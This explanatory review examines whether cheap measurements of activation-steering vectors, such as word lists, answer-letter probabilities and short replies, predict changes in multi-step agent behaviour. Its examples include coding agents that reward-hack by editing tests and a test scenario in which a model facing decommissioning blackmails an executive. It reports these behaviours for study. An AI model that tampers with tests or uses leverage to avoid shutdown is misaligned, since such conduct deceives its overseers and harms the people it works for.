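# Do interventions that shift word probabilities predict changes in agent behaviour?

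## Background: what is changed, what is measured and what is to be predicted

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers use it to test ideas about what those numbers represent, and some propose it as a safety measure, for example to make a model cheat less. They often judge an intervention by which words it makes more likely or how it alters a single reply. But many language models now work as agents, which pursue a task over dozens of steps with access to files, email or a command line. How well these measurements predict the same intervention's effect on an agent's behaviour is an open question. It concerns external validity, the extent to which a finding from one setting holds in the other settings that people want it to describe.

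### From activations to words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer of the model reads from and adds to. The values in that list at a given layer are the model's activations there. The term also covers other intermediate values, but most steering work acts on the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the list holds 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

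After the last layer the model rescales the list and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. The result is one score per token, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

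Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the odds of token $i$ against token $j$ are $e^{z_i - z_j}$. Suppose an intervention raises one token's logit by 2 relative to its only likely alternative. The token's odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, which takes its probability from 50% to 88%, or from 1% to about 7%. The same logit shift can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and a small effect on another, which is one reason for caution in using results from a chat prompt to predict what an agent will do halfway through a task.

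### Building and adding a steering vector

A coding agent may sometimes pass its tests by editing the test file instead of fixing the program. This is reward hacking, which means passing a test or scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. A researcher who wants to make it rarer can use an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's activations while it runs. The usual tool is a steering vector (or direction), a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model toward or away from something.

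To build one, the researcher collects two contrasting sets of text, say passages in which the model plans the shortcut and passages in which it declines the shortcut. The model reads both, the researcher records the activations at one layer, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{decline}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cheat}}$$

When the model later works on a task, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at that layer:

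$$h' = h + a \cdot v$$

The multiplier $a$ is the strength, or dose. Positive values push toward declining and negative values toward cheating. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses two responses to each prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Using the same prompt for both helps cancel out the subject matter in the subtraction.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built nearly the same vector for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They drew on 103 transcripts of the model at work, 42 of which ended in a successful cheat, and had a second language model label the sentences. Their vector points toward cheating, so they subtracted it.

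The contrasting texts need not mention cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) started from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the difference as a direction for a task that is going badly. The simplest method in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position. Meek and colleagues also trained some of their vectors directly, adjusting the numbers until honest continuations became more likely and cheating ones less likely.

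A strength of 5 means little by itself, because activations differ in size between layers and between models. The highest strength in Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another. Many researchers therefore measure the added vector relative to the existing activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the vector's length by the typical length of the activations at that layer. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues state their strengths as such fractions, so −0.25 means subtracting a vector a quarter as long as the activations.

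Adding any vector that large may disrupt a model, and a disrupted agent cheats less simply because it gets less done. Careful researchers therefore repeat the procedure with random vectors of equal length (a random-direction control) and check that the steered model can still solve ordinary problems.

### Five measurements, from cheapest to dearest

The measurement that needs the least compute uses no text. The matrix $W_U$ turns the final activations into scores for words, so a researcher can multiply the steering vector by the same matrix and list the highest-scoring words. This method is called the logit lens. It works to the extent that a layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and early layers often do not. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

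Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a refinement, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$ they compute how a small change in the activations at one position $t$ alters the final activations at that position and at every later position $t'$, and average over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

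For a steering vector $v$, the product $W_U J_\ell v$ ranks words by how strongly the vector disposes the model to produce them, now or later. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses this product to interpret its directions, as do Meek and colleagues. Their cheating direction favours "trick" and "disguised" at one end and Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" at the other.

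The J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe its readings in roughly the first third of the model as noisy. Its formula averages over ordinary text, so the results may not hold for agents facing failed tests. The formula also uses a derivative, which describes small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as adding a steering vector a quarter as long as the activations.

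The next measure is the likelihood of answers written in advance. The researcher writes a question ("The test contradicts the specification. Do you (A) edit the test or (B) report the conflict?") and compares the model's logits for A and B with and without the vector. The model generates no text, so there is no reply to interpret. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a strict version of this design. The researchers fix the vector, layer, position and strength before they look at any test answer, and they use random vectors of matched length as controls.

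A short generated reply is closer to ordinary use. The model answers the same question in its own words, and a person or, more often, another language model judges whether the answer endorses the cheat. Small shifts in probability can now add up or cancel out, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

The remaining two measurements need an agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that connect the model to its surroundings. Most researchers call the harness a scaffold. In a common design, the model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the model's text, and this repeats until the model submits or runs out of turns. Scaffolds vary a good deal. Among the coding agents that *Inside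 the Scaffold* (2026) compares, one gives the model no tools and another gives it 35, and some keep the full history in view while others condense it.

With a scaffold in place, a researcher can measure a single agent decision by giving the model a saved transcript that stops, for instance, just after the third failed test, and recording whether its next command opens the program or the test file. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) studies a simpler decision, whether the model calls a tool at all, and tracks how the rate of tool calls changes with steering strength.

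The run outcome is the most expensive measurement. An agent run is one complete attempt at a task, in which the model reasons, calls tools, reads the results and continues. The outcome is what the model did during the run, such as whether it edited a test file it was told to leave alone. The costs below are rough, except those for the run, which come from Meek and colleagues.

| Measurement | What one data point takes |
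|---|---|
| Favoured words | One matrix multiplication (the J-lens also needs a one-off calculation over about a thousand prompts) |
| Likelihoods of set answers | One pass over perhaps a few hundred tokens |
| Short generated reply | Perhaps a few hundred generated tokens and a judge's verdict |
| One agent decision | One pass over a saved transcript, often thousands of tokens long, and one generated command |
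| Run outcome | Up to 120 turns and roughly 80,000 tokens, about three hours on one data-centre GPU |

Testing one vector at five strengths, with 100 runs at each strength and three GPU-hours per run, takes 1,500 GPU-hours. Random-direction controls on the same scale double that. Each run yields only a yes or a no, so even with 100 runs, a cheating rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. These limits help explain why researchers prefer measurements that need no agent run: favoured words, likelihoods of set answers and short completions. The term "quick readout" refers to any of these measurements.

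### Two tests of agent behaviour

Much of the evidence about agents comes from two test designs. The first, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), measures cheating on code. It alters the tests for existing programming problems so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" variant, a single expected value changes, for example from the correct 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" variant, the test suite requires both values. The agent is instructed to put the written task first and not to change the tests, so it can pass only by cheating. It might edit the tests, or write a program that recognises the test input and returns the wrong answer. An honest agent reports the contradiction and does not pass. The agent gets up to ten submissions and is told after each one which tests failed.

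This design is attractive because the pass rate is the cheating rate, so nobody has to judge intent. However, it leaves out attempted cheats that fail, and later users have changed the definition of cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, for example, treat the cheat as starting with the first edit to a test file. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions (a stricter prompt took GPT-5 from 92% to 1% on one set of problems), so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

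The second design, from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), tests for blackmail. In the *Thought Branches* (2025) adaptation, the model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. The emails include the company's plan to decommission Alex and compromising information about the executive responsible. Nobody asks the model to do anything with that information. Anthropic ran a similar test on its Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail.

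Here the scoring does need a judge. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs its judge to count a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that the information will come out unless the person complies. Merely considering blackmail does not count, and neither does passing the information to somebody else. In the *Thought Branches* version, the model sends its emails as part of one final response, so the scenario is closer to a single agent decision after a lot of reading than to the long run that the word "agentic" suggests.

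### Why safety claims lean on cheap readouts

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A steering vector that suppressed cheating would be valuable, and so would a readout that revealed the intention to cheat beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues present the J-lens as, among other things, a tool for safety audits. But Pinto points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat prompts, while the models they steer are deployed as agents.

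Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers are generally not a safe basis for inferring how an agent will act. A questionnaire might state plainly that a replacement arrives tomorrow and ask whether the model would copy itself to escape. An agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and an email that mentions an upgrade in passing, and would have to work out its situation from these. A questionnaire also typically offers only a few options, while an agent may have a whole computer to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary, and they expect it not to carry over to assessments of a model's internals. Their argument therefore applies more to set answers and short replies than to lists of favoured words.

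The model's weights and the vector are the same in chat and in an agent, so it would be surprising if none of the effect carried over. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large controlled study by Gringras in which the scaffold made little difference to measured safety when the evaluation format stayed constant. The words a vector favours can also make it look less effective than it is. In experiments by Meek and colleagues, the trained vector that eliminated cheating favours mostly bare digits, and nobody would have picked it from its word list.

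### Three meanings of "predict"

A cheap readout can predict a run outcome in three senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

The least demanding prediction is the direction of the change, such as whether the agent cheats less when the vector makes the honest answer more likely. A coin toss gets this right half the time, but the baseline is often higher. Researchers build most candidate vectors to reduce cheating, so if most of them work, someone who always guesses "less" will score well without looking at any readout.

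Ranking matters to a developer who has twenty candidate vectors and the budget to test only three of them in full. The readout needs to put the candidates in roughly the right order, which researchers can check with a rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse). A readout can rank every vector correctly and still get the direction of every effect wrong. For example, it might predict that three vectors will cut cheating by 30, 20 and 10 points when they actually raise it by 5, 10 and 15 points respectively.

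A safety case would need to predict the size of the effect, for instance to support the claim that at strength 4 the agent cheats in fewer than 5% of runs. Comparing sizes at a single strength can be misleading. Suppose the effect follows the same S-shaped curve in both settings, but reaches half its maximum at strength 4 in chat and at strength 6 in the agent. Someone who tests at strength 4 could find that the effect in the agent is a quarter of the effect in chat, and conclude that steering barely works on agents. At strength 10, both curves have levelled off and the difference has vanished. The usual practice is to divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one strength. Pinto objects that this ratio cannot distinguish a weaker effect from one that needs a different strength. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure at several strengths in both settings.

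## Theory: how a shift in word probability grows, fades or reverses over many steps

### One choice between two words

The simplest estimate of a steering vector's effect uses only the output matrix. Suppose a researcher adds $a \cdot v$ to the activations after the last layer, and ignore the final rescaling. The new logits are

$$z' = W_U(h + a v) = z + a\,W_U v$$

so token $i$ gains $a\,(w_i \cdot v)$, where $w_i$ is that token's row of $W_U$. For a choice between tokens $i$ and $j$, only the difference between their gains matters:

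$$\Delta \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = a\,(w_i - w_j)\cdot v$$

The activations $h$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so on this estimate the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount in a chat prompt and in the fortieth turn of an agent run. Doubling the vector's strength would double the shift. The logit lens, which ranks tokens by $w_i \cdot v$, would then capture everything that matters about the vector.

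The estimate leaves out a lot. Researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, so it also changes the outputs of later layers. The J-lens only approximates this effect. The estimate also ignores later tokens and the situations that an agent's earlier choices help create.

### Strength, context and normalisation

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to the next token as the strength changes. Most of their proofs concern a much simplified model with no layers and no normalisation, which stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by an output matrix. They assume that:

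1. The vocabulary divides into separate groups of equal size, one per concept, and all the words in a context come from a single group.
2. A word has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts.
3. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

The steering vector is the usual difference between two averages. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic, because real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. Cheating on a coding task seems to be a clear example of such an abstract concept.

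Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the total to 1:

$$p_a(i) = \frac{p(i)\,e^{a M_i}}{\sum_j p(j)\,e^{a M_j}}$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that show the concept, minus its average in the contexts that do not. It plays the same part as $w_i \cdot v$ above, so the log-odds between two tokens again shift in proportion to the strength. The probabilities themselves behave less simply:

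$$\frac{dp_a(i)}{da} = p_a(i)\,\left(M_i - \bar{M}_a\right)$$

The term $\bar{M}_a$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. This average rises with steering strength, and a token becomes more likely only while its own $M is above the average. Most tokens that a vector favours therefore become more likely at first and then less likely, while the probabilities of the few with the highest $M$ keep rising. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context.

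A small invented example shows why this matters for word-based measurements. Suppose a vector has $M = 1$ for "edit", $M = 2$ for "overwrite" and $M = 0$ for every other word, and a researcher applies it at strength 1 in two contexts:

| Context | "edit" | "overwrite" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating words are rare | 10% → 22% | 1% → 6% | 11% → 28% |
| Cheating words are common | 30% → 15% | 60% → 83% | 90% → 98% |

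Someone who tracked only "edit" would conclude that the vector promotes tampering in one context and discourages it in the other.

The total for a whole concept is better behaved. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the combined probability $P$ of the target concept's words always rises with strength, along an S-shaped curve:

$$\log\frac{P_a}{1-P_a} = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} + \nu(a)$$

The function $\nu$ increases with strength, but never faster than in proportion to it. Context sets the starting point $P_0$ and also affects $\nu$, which depends on how probability is spread among the words inside and outside the concept. So even in this idealised model, the same vector can produce different curves for a chat prompt and an agent transcript.

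Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small steering strengths, the shift in log-odds grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while this damage grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength roughly halves the intended shift and quarters the damage.

For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a limit at high strength. Each layer normalises its input, so the later layers can contribute only a bounded amount, however large the added vector. The vector eventually swamps everything else, and the final normalisation (LN) removes its length and keeps its direction:

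$$z \to W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{as } a \to \infty$$

The formula does not contain the prompt, so at a high enough strength the model produces the same next-token probabilities whatever the task, which makes it useless as an agent. Apart from the rescaling, the right-hand side is the logit-lens score for each word, so the word list is only approximate for an agent that still works and becomes exact once the model no longer responds to its prompt.

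Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer to Qwen3-8B, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and lying. Individual words rose and fell as predicted, most reliably when the vector was added at a middle or late layer. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases, but it was cleaner for joy than for lying and erratic at early layers. The judge caused some of the deviations. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose too early because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad", and a stricter judging prompt removed much of the early rise. The original judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsense text, so these curves measure word choice more than behaviour.

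Subtracting a concept's vector made words unrelated to that concept the most likely. If you subtract a cheating vector from an agent, cheating words may well become rarer, but you can't tell from that what the agent will do instead.

### From one word to a longer text

Once the model has chosen a word, the text itself begins to influence what follows, and it can reinforce the vector or work against it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted one equation to both influences. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of, for example, a psychopathic personality. Before each question they showed it up to 128 similar questions with answers in character, and they steered it toward or away from the same personality. The log-odds of an answer in character followed

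$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + k a + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $b$, $k$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. The vector adds a fixed amount, and the examples add evidence with diminishing returns. Predictions for strengths outside the fitted data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, although the equation fails at large strengths.

Because the two terms add, a vector that suppresses a behaviour at the start of a text can be outweighed as examples of it accumulate, and the answers then flip fairly suddenly. An agent's transcript fills up with its own actions, so one small cheat might act as an example and make the next one more likely. This is an extrapolation, because the examples in this experiment were ready-made questions and answers.

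Text can also bring a steered model back to its original topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability while the steering vector was still active. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its steered responses, and each of four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%, and an agent's instructions to check its work might have a similar effect.

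Measuring only the first few words would have missed every one of these recoveries. Recoveries may be less common, though, when the vector fits the context better, and a push toward a quick way to pass a test is less obviously out of place than a push toward body positions.

The effect of a vector also depends on where in the text it is added. Most researchers add it at every token. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied which tokens received it, while keeping the vector, its strength and the share of steered tokens the same. They tried to make short continuations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. Their simpler method steers the tokens whose activations point least toward the target. CLABS, a more elaborate version, also tracks how far the last few tokens have fallen short of it.

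When only a small share of the tokens were steered, both methods changed the text two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. With about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. It also did less damage than steering every token, which raised perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) from 23 to 41 in a test of instruction following on Gemma with the toxicity vector. In the same test, CLABS at half the tokens left perplexity at about 24.

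To analyse the stability of CLABS, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a simple model of how a push carries over from one token to the next:

$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + (1-\phi)s_0 + g m_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $s_t$ measures how strongly the activations at token $t$ point toward the target, $s_0$ is the level without steering, and $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise. A single push adds $g$ at the next token, then $\phi g$, then $\phi^2 g$, and so on. If $\phi$ were 0.8, only about a tenth of the push would remain ten tokens later, while steering every token would build up to five times the initial effect of a single push. In an agent, however, the effects of a push can outlast the push itself, since a test file the agent has deleted stays deleted.

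The experiments covered two small models and no agents, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or agents. But they suggest that quick readouts may not predict how a vector changes an agent's behaviour. A question such as "Do you edit the test or report the conflict?" measures the vector's effect at the token where the model answers. In an agent run, the decisive token may be a file name in a command or a word in the reasoning many lines earlier, where the same vector may have much more or much less influence.

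### From one decision to a whole run

The examples below use invented numbers and treat a run as a series of steps with fixed probabilities. Real agents are less regular, but even in this simple model, a small shift at each step can grow or reverse.

Suppose an agent reaches 20 points at which it could cheat, with an independent 2% chance of cheating at each. The chance that it cheats at least once is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. A vector that adds 0.7 to the log-odds of cheating roughly doubles the odds at each point. The chance at each point rises to 3.9%, and the chance of cheating at least once rises to about 55%.

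A chat test could easily miss this. The same shift adds only 1.5 points on a single question where the model already chooses the cheating answer 97% of the time. On a question that starts at 2%, it adds about 2 points, raising the expected number of cheating answers in 32 sampled replies from 0.6 to 1.3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out more generally that sampling can miss a real shift in probability while the relevant words remain rare.

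In this example, the vector's effect on the run peaks at about 25 points with 34 opportunities to cheat, then shrinks. With 200 opportunities, the agent is almost certain to cheat even without the vector, so the vector adds less than 2 points.

Agents can also give up. Take a task with no honest solution, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and suppose that at each step the agent cheats with probability $c$, gives up with probability $g$ and otherwise keeps working. The chance that it eventually cheats is the sum over all the steps at which it might do so:

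$$P = c + (1-c-g)\,c + (1-c-g)^2\,c + \dots = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If an agent has a 3% chance of cheating and a 20% chance of giving up at each step, 13% of runs end in cheating. If a vector makes the agent more persistent and cuts the chance of giving up to 5%, that share rises to 37.5%, although the chance of cheating at each step is still 3%. With a limit of ten steps, the share rises from 12% to 21%. A readout that covers only cheating words would show no effect. This is a practical concern because researchers have measured changes in persistence in steered coding agents.

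The effect can also reverse. If a vector raises the chance of cheating at each step from 3% to 4.5% and the chance of giving up from 5% to 20%, the chance that the agent eventually cheats falls from 37.5% to 18%. A researcher who looked only at the cheating words would find that cheating had become 50% more likely at each step and wrongly predict more of it overall.

Medical statisticians call this structure competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes it as a starting state with two final states, the event of interest and a competing event. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk* points out that a factor can make an event more common indirectly, by lowering the rates of competing events.

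The formula also suggests a better readout. The odds of eventual cheating are $c/g$, so cheating becomes more common only if the vector multiplies the chance of cheating by more than it multiplies the chance of giving up. If the agent makes each choice with a single token, the direct estimate gives the change in the log-odds for the whole run:

$$\Delta \log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,(w_{\text{cheat}} - w_{\text{give up}})\cdot v$$

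The right alternative to offer alongside "edit the test" is therefore "report the conflict" rather than "keep debugging", because reporting the conflict ends the run and debugging does not.

None of this arithmetic accounts for how the agent reacts to its own mistakes. Suppose an agent cheats only after a failed attempt, and a vector halves the chance that it cheats after each failure, from 4% to 2%. If the vector also makes the agent worse at programming, so that it fails 15 times per run instead of 5, the chance that it cheats at some point in the run rises from 18% to 26%.

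### When a cheap readout should predict a run outcome

In theory, low-compute readouts work best when the outcome depends on one decision after a fixed text. The blackmail scenario in *Thought Branches* is fairly close to this case. In longer runs, the requirements depend on what the researcher wants to predict.

To predict whether cheating will rise or fall, a readout must compare cheating with the other ways a run can end. The vector must also not greatly change how often the agent faces the choice. A list of cheating words is enough only if the vector does not affect the other endings.

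A readout of the shift in log-odds is enough to rank vectors if they change nothing else. In the example with 20 opportunities, a larger shift always means more cheating per run. The ranking becomes unreliable if some of the vectors also affect persistence or coding ability. Comparing word lists for vectors from different layers adds more error, since later layers can change each vector's effect by a different amount.

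The size of the effect also depends on how likely the agent is to cheat at each decision without steering, how many such decisions it faces and how often its runs end in other ways. A researcher could estimate all three from unsteered runs, measure the vector's effect at decision points saved from those runs, and calculate the expected change. This would take far less compute than full steered runs at every strength, but it would fail if steering led the agent into situations that do not occur in the unsteered runs.

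## One-turn comparisons: likelihoods of set answers against generated text

Researchers can check a likelihood readout without running an agent. They ask the model a question, record the probabilities it assigns to the set answers, then let it write a reply and compare the reply with those probabilities. If likelihoods mispredict a single reply, there is little reason to trust them to predict what an agent will do over a hundred turns.

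### The scored letter and the written answer

The problem first came up in ordinary benchmarks, without any steering. A common way to score a multiple-choice test is to take the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that letter with the option that six chat models chose in their written replies. They asked each model 414 opinion questions, ten times each with the options in a different order, and trained a classifier to identify the option each written reply chose.

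The letter and the written answer differed in 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, and in 13% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 51% for Llama 2 7B to 9% for Mixtral 8x7B.

In many of the mismatches on opinion questions, one letter scored highest but the model refused to give an opinion in its written reply. Other replies opened with a preamble such as "Sure", so the first-token probabilities were measured at a position where no letter was about to appear. The prompt format also mattered. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the top-scoring letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

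Reordering the options also changed the written answers less than it changed the scored letter in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same pattern except in a Mistral model, where the letter and the text matched and the two methods were about equally robust.

All of these models date from 2023, and the gap was smaller in larger Llama models, so I don't expect a figure near 66% from a current model.

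This kind of mismatch also doesn't necessarily invalidate a steering experiment. The experiment compares the same readout with and without the vector, so if the letter readout is off by the same amount both times, the error cancels.

### Steering effects measured on answer letters

Subtracting one average from another is usually called *contrastive activation addition*. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used this method to build vectors from multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in, then tested each vector on 50 held-out questions in the same format. The vectors shifted the answers for every behaviour tested. The paper also says the method has to work in open-ended text to be useful.

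Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, extended the test to 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Their measure is the difference between the logits of the answer that shows the behaviour ($y^+$) and the answer that does not ($y^-$):

$$m = z(y^+) - z(y^-)$$

They computed $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the vector's "steerability". The averages don't show how much this slope varied between questions. On several datasets, the vector moved $m$ in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

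In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of these datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. For each vector, the thesis reports the average effect size, $\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m$, and the share of questions for which $\Delta m$ is negative. Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

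Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but with every kind, between 29% and 43% of questions still moved the wrong way. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. They tended to succeed on the same datasets, but much less consistently on the same individual questions. An average over 500 questions may therefore be little help in predicting the effect on any one of them, which matters for agents because an agent test may use only one scenario, as the blackmail test does.

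Some of the reversals depend on which answer the model favours before steering. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, looked separately at questions where Llama 2 7B Chat already favoured the target answer. Adding the vector made that answer less likely on average for all seven behaviours studied, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. This cannot happen in the idealised model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test set full of questions where the model initially favours a different answer will make the vector look more effective.

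Changes to the prompt usually weakened the effect without removing it. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and found that vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked. The vectors generalised best where the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety uses, where the aim is often to produce behaviour the model does not normally show. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), however, concludes that steering can be expected to work only on the kind of data that produced the vector.

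### The same behaviours in open text

A steering vector can produce the intended answer when the model chooses between lettered options but fail when the model writes its own answer. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility (here, accepting correction from humans). They asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that made it speak more formally. Given two options, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". Given the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". This single example shows that the two tests can give different results, but not how often they do.

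Pres and colleagues set four requirements for evaluating a steering method:

1. The test uses open-ended generation, in a context close to the intended use.
2. It takes account of the model's probabilities as well as the text it happens to produce.
3. It allows comparisons between different behaviours.
4. It compares the steered model with a baseline, normally the same model without steering.

The first two requirements are hard to meet together, and the test that Pres and colleagues built is a compromise. They had GPT-4 write two replies to each of 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each full reply. The corrigibility vector made the uncorrigible replies slightly less likely, but it did not make the corrigible ones more likely. This test scores full replies instead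 of single letters, but the steered model still writes nothing, and it might never produce the replies that GPT-4 wrote.

Im and Li ran both kinds of test on a larger scale. In the first, they measured the average probability of the target answer letter. In the second, they removed the options, let the model reply freely and had GPT-4 rate out of 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour. The table gives their results for the standard difference-of-averages vector. "One-boxing" is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an accurate predictor.

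| Behaviour | Probability of target letter: vector added / subtracted | Rating of written reply: vector added / subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 88% / 23% | 10.0 / 9.6 |
| Corrigibility | 86% / 24% | 7.0 / 4.8 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 69% / 14% | 0.5 / 0.3 |
| Self-awareness | 65% / 14% | 9.2 / 8.4 |
| Survival instinct | 62% / 22% | 5.3 / 4.4 |
| Wealth seeking | 64% / 28% | 8.9 / 8.5 |
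| One-boxing | 65% / 32% | 8.2 / 5.6 |

The letter test and the text agree on direction in all seven rows, although always guessing "up" would have done equally well. The sizes of the gaps do not match. Refusal has the largest gap in the letter test and almost none in the text, while one-boxing has the smallest gap in the letter test and the largest in the text. The rank correlation between the two gaps is about −0.5 across the seven behaviours. With so few behaviours, that is compatible with no relation, but it does not support using the letter test to rank effects in text.

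The letter test did somewhat better at ranking methods. Im and Li compared four ways of building a vector, and the difference of averages came first on all seven behaviours in the letter test. In generated text it came first on four and second on the other three, behind a vector taken from a linear classifier. Choosing a method by the letter test could still mean a much smaller effect on the text. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector moved the rating by 7.6 points and the difference of averages moved it by 2.3.

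The two tests used slightly different interventions. For the letter test, Im and Li chose the best strength for each vector from a range up to 3. For the generated-text test, they built new vectors from full written answers and used a strength of 1. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the vectors and strengths rather than the readouts.

A more recent comparison found closer agreement. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, ICML 2026 workshop) presented Power Steering, a fast way to find directions at one layer that strongly affect a later layer. It compared Power Steering with MELBO, a slower method with the same aim, and with contrastive activation addition, on Qwen3-14B and seven sets of questions about AI risk. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, and this was clear from first-token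 logits. The two were nearly tied on the logits, but MELBO had a modest advantage in generated text, so the logits were not enough to choose between them.

In *Power Steering*, a longer write-up of the method, the author compared 12 candidate vectors per method and picked the one with the largest and most regular effect on the logits. The author then used the chosen vectors to generate replies to 60 prompts from each of two datasets. The share of corrigible answers changed roughly in line with the strength applied, which is encouraging. But the author didn't generate text with the rejected vectors in this comparison, so we don't know whether one of them would have done better.

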